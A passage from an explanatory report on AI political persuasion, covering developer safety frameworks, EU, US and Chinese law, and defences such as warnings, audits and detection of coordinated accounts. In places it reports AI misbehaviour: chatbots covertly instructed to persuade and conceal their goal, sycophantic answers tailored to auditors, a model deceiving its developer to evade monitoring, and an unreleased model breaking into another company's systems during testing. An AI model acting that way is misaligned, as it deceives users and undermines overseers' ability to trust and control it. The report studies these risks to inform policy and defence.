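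The scores themselves are less useful. Aydin gives every type of attack the same value for impact, so the scores don't measure how much harm each would do. Aydin also adjusts each success rate for differences between models, then rescales the results so that the lowest becomes zero and the highest ten. Attacks that confused a model about its role therefore scored zero, even though they succeeded in about 22 percent of trials in the typical model. The trials mostly concern outsiders who mislead an AI system with cleverly written inputs. The scheme offers the right vocabulary for describing a company that misleads its own users, but it relies on that company to carry out the assessment.

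### Don't trust-and-safety teams already do this?

Many companies would say they haven't overlooked these harms. Large platforms have trust-and-safety teams, which write and enforce rules about what users may post and how they may behave. Twitter suspended the accounts that spread false election dates in 2018, OpenAI bans users who run influence operations, and Google can push planted pages down its search results. On this view, security teams are right to concentrate on breaches, and asking them to judge political posts would only distract them from work that nobody else can do.

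This argument is strong for fake accounts and planted pages. A separate team may well be better at this work, since an expert in network intrusions has no special ability to recognise a false consensus. The remaining problem is mostly coordination. If an operator runs some hijacked accounts and some invented ones, the security team may see the first group and the trust-and-safety team may see the second, but neither sees the whole campaign. Shared labels such as DISARM's could help without moving the work to a different department.

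The argument fails when the company causes the harm. A trust-and-safety team can suspend a user, but it can't overrule the owner who employs it. After the May episode, xAI promised a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Such a team could catch an accident or an unapproved edit, but would have no reason to treat an edit Musk requested as a fault. Somebody outside the company has to be able to see what changed, through published prompts or tests of the answers. Users seem to want this, as the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed overwhelmingly favoured transparency about system prompts.

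### Who gets to authorise influence?

A more serious objection is that treating beliefs as assets to secure could give governments or companies control over speech. In computer security, the owner of an asset decides who may change it, and everyone else is an intruder. If a government took responsibility for citizens' "cognitive assets", it could describe a critical newspaper as an unauthorised influence. The Missouri attorney general's letters to AI companies about how chatbots ranked Donald Trump show that officials will use the language of consumer protection or fairness against answers they dislike. Security language could be more dangerous, because security teams often act quickly and in secret. That makes sense when they are blocking malware, but people whose posts are removed need an explanation and a way to appeal.

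Allred and colleagues' version avoids the word "unauthorised", but it raises a similar difficulty because somebody has to decide which information is sound. That is easy for a polling date and much harder for a claim about whether postal voting is safe enough.

The objection is decisive against any framework that protects people from influence as such, since nobody needs permission to try to change a voter's mind. It has less force against rules about concealment. Officials can require companies to publish changes to their system prompts, or ban one operator from posing as a thousand people, without deciding whether the content is true. Voters can then judge an argument for themselves, knowing who is making it.

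Even rules of this kind can go too far. A platform that demanded everyone's identity papers would expose dissidents and whistleblowers, who often need false names. But a dissident with a false name still speaks as one person. A rule can target deception about how many people are speaking, as with the thousand invented bus drivers, without banning anonymity.

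## How do AI developers' safety frameworks and the law treat manipulation?

A frontier safety framework is a published set of rules stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Most of their thresholds concern weapons, hacking and AI that escapes human control. Developers disagree about whether the frameworks should also cover persuasion.

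### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had four levels of risk, and OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept it at "medium" or below. The top level for persuasion described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests.

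No released model was rated above medium for persuasion, but in February 2025 OpenAI kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its interface for developers while it reconsidered how to assess that risk.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't specify which criteria they fail. The second column below compares the criteria with the evidence on persuasion.

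| OpenAI's criterion | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable path | AI could incite mass violence, for example, though its effects outside experiments are poorly documented |
| Measurable: tests can track the potential for that harm | Experiments measure changes of opinion well, but not how often these lead to severe harm |
| Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A manipulated election might cause neither |
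| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | People ran influence operations long before, but AI makes them cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can put it right | Opinions shift slowly and often drift back, but an election result is hard to undo |

OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In the meantime, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on the company's rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

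Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detected political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that society has to respond to much of the problem, but argues that OpenAI should still prepare for a model as persuasive as the one described in its old top risk level.

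The critics have a good case that OpenAI should at least have made persuasion a "research category". The 2025 framework created these categories for risks, such as nuclear weapons, that don't yet meet all five criteria. For these risks, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

Investigating misuse also can't replace testing. An investigator looking for rule-breaking users would have had no reason to notice that the later version of GPT-4o in the British experiments was more persuasive than the earlier one.

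OpenAI is changing the framework again, but for other reasons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026, after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still refers to the April 2025 framework when it rates a new model's hacking ability.

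### Manipulation returns in the compliance documents

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It does list harmful manipulation, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control, and defines manipulation to include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

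For three of the four risks, OpenAI sets three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets no tiers for manipulation, an area it calls "exploratory", and says it is still in the early stages of working out an approach. It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The early stage of this work can't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

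The preference for monitoring makes some sense for influence operations. No test of the model could have predicted how far the "Fish Food" posts would spread, since that depended mostly on the accounts that published them. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and monitoring begins after people have started using the model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for persuading the public. It mentions manipulation mainly as a sign that a model has gone wrong. For example, it recommends that developers of widely trusted AI systems collect evidence that their models aren't inclined to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, does cover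 harmful manipulation and includes a tiered system for evaluating models (Anthropic, 2026).

Meta's position is the narrowest. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to July 2025, covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for persuasion. Meta also declined to sign the EU code of practice that led other companies to write about manipulation.

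OpenAI and Anthropic include mass persuasion in the documents they wrote for regulators but leave it out of the thresholds they chose for themselves. They would probably have published much less about it without the law.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Unlike the other companies, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations that DeepMind has identified as high-stakes. The changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

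If tests suggest that a model may soon reach the threshold, Google assesses how close it is and prepares a response. Once a model has reached the threshold, Google needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely. The definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so the odds ratios from DeepMind's experiments alone don't show how close a model is to the threshold. DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

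The framework also recommends that companies protect models at this level of manipulation capability from theft with security level 2+, which aims to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends stricter security for AI that can automate AI research. DeepMind argues that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so the benefits of very strict security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation.

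DeepMind also recommends this level for models that help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, so the recommendation is less dismissive of manipulation than it may sound. The argument about speed works for a false belief that spreads over months, but not for a fake video on the eve of an election. A better argument for moderate security is that a campaigner who can make a small, freely available model persuasive, as the British researchers did, has little need to steal Google's model.

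A bigger limitation is that DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors". The threshold would therefore not cover a model that flatters its users by accident or a company that slants its own chatbot, though other Google policies may apply.

### Do thresholds suit slow harm?

These frameworks work best when a single capability could lead directly to a disaster. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, one user might be enough to cause a disaster, so it makes sense to test the model before release and withhold it if it fails.

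Harm from persuasion depends heavily on how many people a model reaches. Suppose one chatbot shifts each user's opinion by 10 points but discusses politics with only 1,000 people, while another shifts each user's opinion by 1 point and reaches 10 million. The first would score ten times higher on a test of capability, but the second causes a thousand times as much total change. The number of users may grow long after the test, and a new system prompt can change which way the chatbot pushes them.

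A threshold also needs an identifiable harmful event, such as a weapons attack, which has a date and a death toll. If a slanted chatbot moves public opinion by a tenth of a point a month, there is no particular day on which it caused severe harm, and other influences on opinion make it hard to prove that the chatbot caused any harm.

There is still a serious case for keeping the frameworks narrow. Crossing a threshold can stop a release or halt development, so the threshold has to describe something rare. If it meant "more persuasive than a campaign advertisement", several models from 2025 would already have crossed it, including ones that talked people out of conspiracy theories. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and a company that treats every social harm as a catastrophe may pay less attention to the few that could kill thousands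 of people. Many voters would also object to a company deciding how much political persuasion is acceptable.

These are good arguments against an automatic ban on persuasive models but weaker ones against testing, because a company could measure how persuasive each major release is and publish the result without promising to withhold anything. The results would also reveal gradual increases too small to cross a single high threshold.

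### What EU law forbids and requires

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

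The Act avoids part of the philosophers' dispute over intent, because a system can break the law through its effect even if nobody had a harmful objective. The Act's introductory text also mentions harm that accumulates over time. The requirement of significant harm is still hard to meet in politics. A chatbot that frightens someone into emptying their savings account probably meets it. If a chatbot tricks someone into missing an election, a court would have to decide whether a lost vote is significant harm, since the introductory text emphasises health and financial interests. A slight shift in opinion, like the one in the eight-week experiment on basic income, would be even harder to bring under the ban.

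The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply without proof of harm. People must be told that they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious. Providers of AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but lawmakers agreed to give providers of generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks. None of these duties would reveal a hidden political instruction, because a chatbot can identify itself as an AI and still have one.

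The Act also classifies AI systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Lawmakers agreed to postpone those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. Following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is one way to show that they comply, although it isn't conclusive proof. The drafters' introduction to the code, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the code would affect.

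The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and to set measurable risk tiers for each. It describes harmful manipulation as attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly over several exchanges and when people can't reasonably detect the influence. OpenAI's public governance framework has no risk tiers for manipulation, but it is a summary, and the full version that regulators can see may include them. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties with fines.

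The Digital Services Act covers how content spreads, which tests of models don't measure. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to elections and public debate, and then reduce those risks. The assessment must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation, so it is well suited to AI swarms. In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election.

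This law applies less clearly to chatbots. Grok is part of X, which is large enough to have these duties, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding it. The investigation arose mainly from sexualised images, but the duty to assess risks also applies to political answers. A chatbot with its own app falls under the strictest rules only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine.

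### Would a manipulation campaign be a reportable incident?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Harm counts as such an incident if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

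The law also lists some incidents involving stolen models, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The table applies these definitions to four invented events.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives half a million voters the wrong election date | No, because nobody is injured and no property is lost |
| A false rumour from an unsupervised AI swarm sets off a riot in which 60 people die | Probably not, unless the swarm had escaped control or its own conduct amounted to murder or assault |
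| Unsupervised AI agents trick savers out of $1.2 billion | Possibly, as theft by false pretences, if the losses count as a single incident |
| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A model can therefore trigger a report by deceiving its developer, before it harms anyone, but usually not by deceiving a million voters. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's definitions, so it would miss the same campaigns.

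The EU defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition includes deaths, damage to property and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a campaign that stopped people from voting might qualify. Someone would still have to show that the model led to the breach.

### Free speech in the United States

American lawmakers couldn't simply copy the EU's ban, because the First Amendment protects most political persuasion, including much that is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection just because it is false. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds.

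False polling dates are easier to prohibit. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a prohibition would cover someone who uses AI to spread a wrong date on purpose, but not a chatbot that gives a wrong date by accident.

Disclosure rules are more likely than bans to survive in court, though courts limit them too. Since 2019, California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. An AI swarm posing as local voters would seem to break that law, but enforcing it would require finding the operator. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as disinformation.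 A law that required companies to publish their system prompts might face a similar challenge.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to accept that the output of Character.AI, a companion app, was protected. If higher courts ruled that such output is not protected, states would have more room to regulate manipulative design, although users would still have their own right to receive information.

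### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates emotional manipulation more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft barred providers from pushing users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". It also barred them from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and required them to let users leave easily. These provisions would clearly apply to a companion chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

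These rules cover kinds of product design that American and European laws mostly address only indirectly. But the same draft banned content that harms national security or spreads rumours that disrupt social order, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese users therefore have some protection from companies that exploit their loneliness, but very little from political influence that the state approves of, such as a chatbot slanted towards the government's views.

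## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Experiments suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI, as EU law requires, does not make the chatbot less persuasive, but that warning them about what the chatbot may be trying to do roughly halves its effect. The table ranks the main defences by strength of evidence, strongest first.

| Defence | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
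| Warning users about persuasion, or revealing a chatbot's instructions | Three randomised experiments | May weaken accurate arguments too |
| Flagging manipulative replies during a chat | One randomised experiment | No reliable way to spot such replies from the text |
| Repeated outside audits of chatbots' answers | Several studies have detected slant or unexplained changes | Miss personalised answers and private chatbots |
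| Detecting coordinated accounts | Has caught simple bots, but unproven against AI swarms | Can flag real movements |
| Provenance labels on files | Can show where a file came from, but not that it is true | Easy to remove |
| Proof that an account belongs to a person | Proposal only | Threatens anonymity |
| An "AI Influence Observatory" to share evidence | Proposal only | Needs data that platforms hold |

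### Warnings before a conversation

People tend to resist persuasion when they recognise it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a four-sentence warning could prompt this. The warning was that chatbots can sound confident without being balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or to present one side of an issue.

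In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Without a warning, views moved about 8.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side. Warnings cut this by 48 percent (margin of error 37 to 60 percent). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no clear extra protection.

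Neither experiment had a group that skipped the conversation, so part of the 8.4 points may be drift back towards the middle of the scale. If so, the warnings removed more than 48 percent of the real persuasion. But people who have just read a warning may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their mind, which would make the warnings look more effective than they were.

The warning costs almost nothing to display, and it didn't significantly lower trust in AI generally. But participants read it only once, just before a single conversation. Someone who saw the same four sentences every day would probably stop reading them.

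A longer lesson might have a more lasting effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes role-playing as a language model in training, which lowered their odds of being persuaded by AI. The exercise also improved their AI literacy, but that didn't explain their resistance, so it is unclear which parts of the exercise a school should copy.

### Revealing what the chatbot is for

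In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the label that EU law requires with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults each talk with a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had persuaded people on them before. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue and how, and to hide its goal.

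Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30 percent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. A label might have more effect on a social media post, where readers may not know that AI wrote it.

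Seeing the chatbot's instructions also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. A campaign therefore has good reason to hide its instructions or publish a milder version, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal may have put people off more than learning that it had a goal. If so, disclosure would do less harm to a campaign that was open about its goal.

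### Flags during a conversation

Smith and colleagues tested notices that appear while a chatbot is manipulating someone. Their interface, DISARM, is unrelated to the framework of the same name for describing influence operations. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. For this group, tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and named the aim it might serve.

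Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it. This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the interface could read the tactic the chatbot planned before each reply, an advantage no real product would have. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, it agreed with two human annotators only slightly more than expected by chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Google DeepMind had the same difficulty when it counted manipulative cues.

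A working version would therefore miss some manipulation and flag some honest advice. It would also need a trustworthy owner, because a company that slants its own chatbot is unlikely to install a tool that exposes the slant. A browser extension from another developer could expose the slant, but it would have to read people's private conversations.

### Flattery is harder to warn against

A warning helps less when the chatbot agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and one version of the banner added that such validation can harm relationships.

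Both banners made people trust the chatbot a little less and made them less inclined to return to it. But people remained about as sure they were in the right, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The results are still consistent with a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured.

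People can argue back if they know a chatbot is trying to change their mind, but flattery gives them nothing to argue against. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the banners didn't reduce users' feeling of being understood, which may be how flattery works. They worry that such labels offer a false sense of protection, and recommend changing the model's behaviour instead, for example by having it ask questions before taking sides.

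### Do warnings weaken accurate arguments?

Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results don't show whether people became more discerning or just harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied a chatbot that argued for a view backed by good evidence. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful.

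Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike. Among participants who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the strongest version, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. In the first group, 34 percent dropped the belief completely, compared with 22 percent in the second. Participants who saw the strongest version also wrote and argued more, trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general, and were less willing to use one to challenge their opinions again.

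A politician could use this kind of message to protect supporters from an accurate correction. But it is more hostile than Orchinik and Rand's warning, and a milder message may do less damage. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the chatbot still persuaded participants who knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. People may object more to persuasion by the other side than to persuasion in general.

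Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how many conversations are misleading. Suppose an accurate conversation moves someone 10 points towards the truth and a misleading one moves them 10 points away. If a warning reduces the first effect by 28 percent (2.8 points) and the second by 48 percent (4.8 points), it helps overall only if more than about 37 percent of conversations are misleading. The two reductions come from different warnings, so the threshold is only illustrative, but it suggests that warning people about chatbots instructed to persuade is better than putting the same warning on every chatbot.

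### Auditing chatbots from outside

Users can't easily tell that a chatbot has changed its answers, because each person sees only their own conversations. An outside auditor can ask it the same questions every day, as in Kröger and Barkett's test for altered prompts. Judges who don't know the date also score each answer's slant, to show which way the answers have moved. If answers about postal voting that usually score within 0.1 points of neutral suddenly average 0.6 points towards one party, something has probably changed.

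News can also change answers, so the auditor needs some questions that events shouldn't affect. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, included both these and questions that events could affect. From July to November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions about the US election to 12 models almost daily. They found that answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts matched updates the companies had announced, and others had no known explanation.

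The study cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. That is cheap for a record of how a dozen models behaved during a presidential election, and nobody could have reconstructed that record afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wants such monitoring to become routine but warns that covering many topics and countries over time is costly and complex. Velez and colleagues also recommend audits, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes.

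Asking a chatbot the same questions over time can catch crude changes in its answers. According to The Decoder, Grok's answer on the number of genders was "potentially infinite" on 8 July 2025, but its answer three days later dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff". But publicising such a change doesn't force the company to reverse it.

### What an audit can miss

Chatbots may answer an auditor differently from how they answer other people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker claimed to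 be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent, partly because it was already high.

When the models were asked who had written a question that didn't identify its author, they described a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. They also usually predicted that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. A chatbot may therefore look left-leaning in an audit partly because it is giving the answer it predicts the auditor wants. This matters less when audits are used to detect changes in a chatbot, since the auditor stays the same, but an audit could miss a change that affects only some users.

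*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who revealed their politics through small talk before asking about abortion. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while the later Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. The study reports that Grok's average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would have missed the change. Testing with scripted users of different politics can reveal such changes, but auditors must ask every question again for each type of user they add.

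Real users have longer histories than scripted ones. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions in the days before the midterms, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice recommended a choice outright. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but an auditor with a new account would have missed it. Recruiting real users is slow and raises privacy problems, so these audits are hard to run daily.

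Auditors also can't test a chatbot that its operator keeps private. In the agent campaigns from Iran, China and Israel, an auditor could have tested the public versions of the models, but not the instructions that operators gave their own copies. The only visible evidence was what the accounts posted.

### Detecting coordination on platforms

A platform can look for accounts that act together by comparing when accounts post, what they share and how they word it. Fifty accounts that share the same articles about postal voting within a minute of each other every day for a month are probably connected, whereas two neighbours might do so once by chance. Schroeder and colleagues favour this approach because it doesn't require anyone to rule on which claims are true.

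False positives are a serious problem because fake accounts may be rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, including a thousand fake ones run as a swarm, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of real people. It would flag 900 fakes and 9,990 real people. If the platform automatically suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 11 real people for each fake.

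These mistakes would also affect particular people, such as union members whose accounts look coordinated because their union asked them to post about postal voting at noon. Schroeder and colleagues accept that real movements often come in sudden bursts that are hard to tell from a swarm. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes. Human review would help too, but it costs money and takes time during an election.

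Attackers will also adapt. A swarm can vary its posting times as well as its wording, or learn to imitate a real movement. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, and hope to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible. They also propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. A swarm could abuse these shields by falsely reporting its opponents.

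Platforms have mixed motives, since fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want outside audits and financial penalties, such as removal from app stores for platforms that don't comply. They warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

### Proving who is human and where a file came from

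Proof of personhood would make it harder to create fake accounts in bulk. A trusted organisation would check once that someone is a real person and issue them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, that person could show a platform that they hold a credential without revealing their name, and the platform could limit how many accounts each credential opens. An operator who wanted a thousand accounts would need credentials from many people.

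Operators could still buy credentials or hijack verified accounts, and a verified person could still let AI write every post. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that fingerprints or face scans create privacy risks. The researchers suggest verified but anonymous posting, repeated checks and small subscription fees. Dissidents may not trust a promise of anonymity if their government runs the scheme. A $1 monthly fee would cost the owner of a thousand accounts $12,000 a year. That might deter a hoaxer, but probably not the pro-Russian network that proposed spending up to $600,000 a year in Africa.

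Provenance labels apply to files instead of people. Under C2PA, the best-known standard, a photograph or video carries a signed record that can show what made it and how it was edited. If anyone alters the file without updating the record, the two no longer match. A county could sign a video about polling dates so that voters could check that it came from the county.

The provenance record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips it out, so a missing label proves nothing. A correct label is also weak evidence of truth, because a hoaxer can put a false caption on a genuine video. These labels mostly help honest sources prove that material is theirs, and are less useful for exposing deception. They could also hurt a witness who removed the record to stay safe, by making unlabelled recordings look suspicious.

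### Sharing the evidence

A swarm that works across several platforms leaves each company with only part of the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-profits and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. It would combine technical signals with journalism and information from whistleblowers. Regulators could use its reports to support penalties, but the observatory could not impose penalties itself.

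To estimate a campaign's effects, the observatory would need records of the posts in people's feeds, like those used to study the 2016 Russian campaign. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms, and Schroeder and colleagues want wider access in secure settings that protect users' privacy. A leak could still do serious harm, because records of what people read can reveal their politics, health or sexuality.

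Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading material, and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns.
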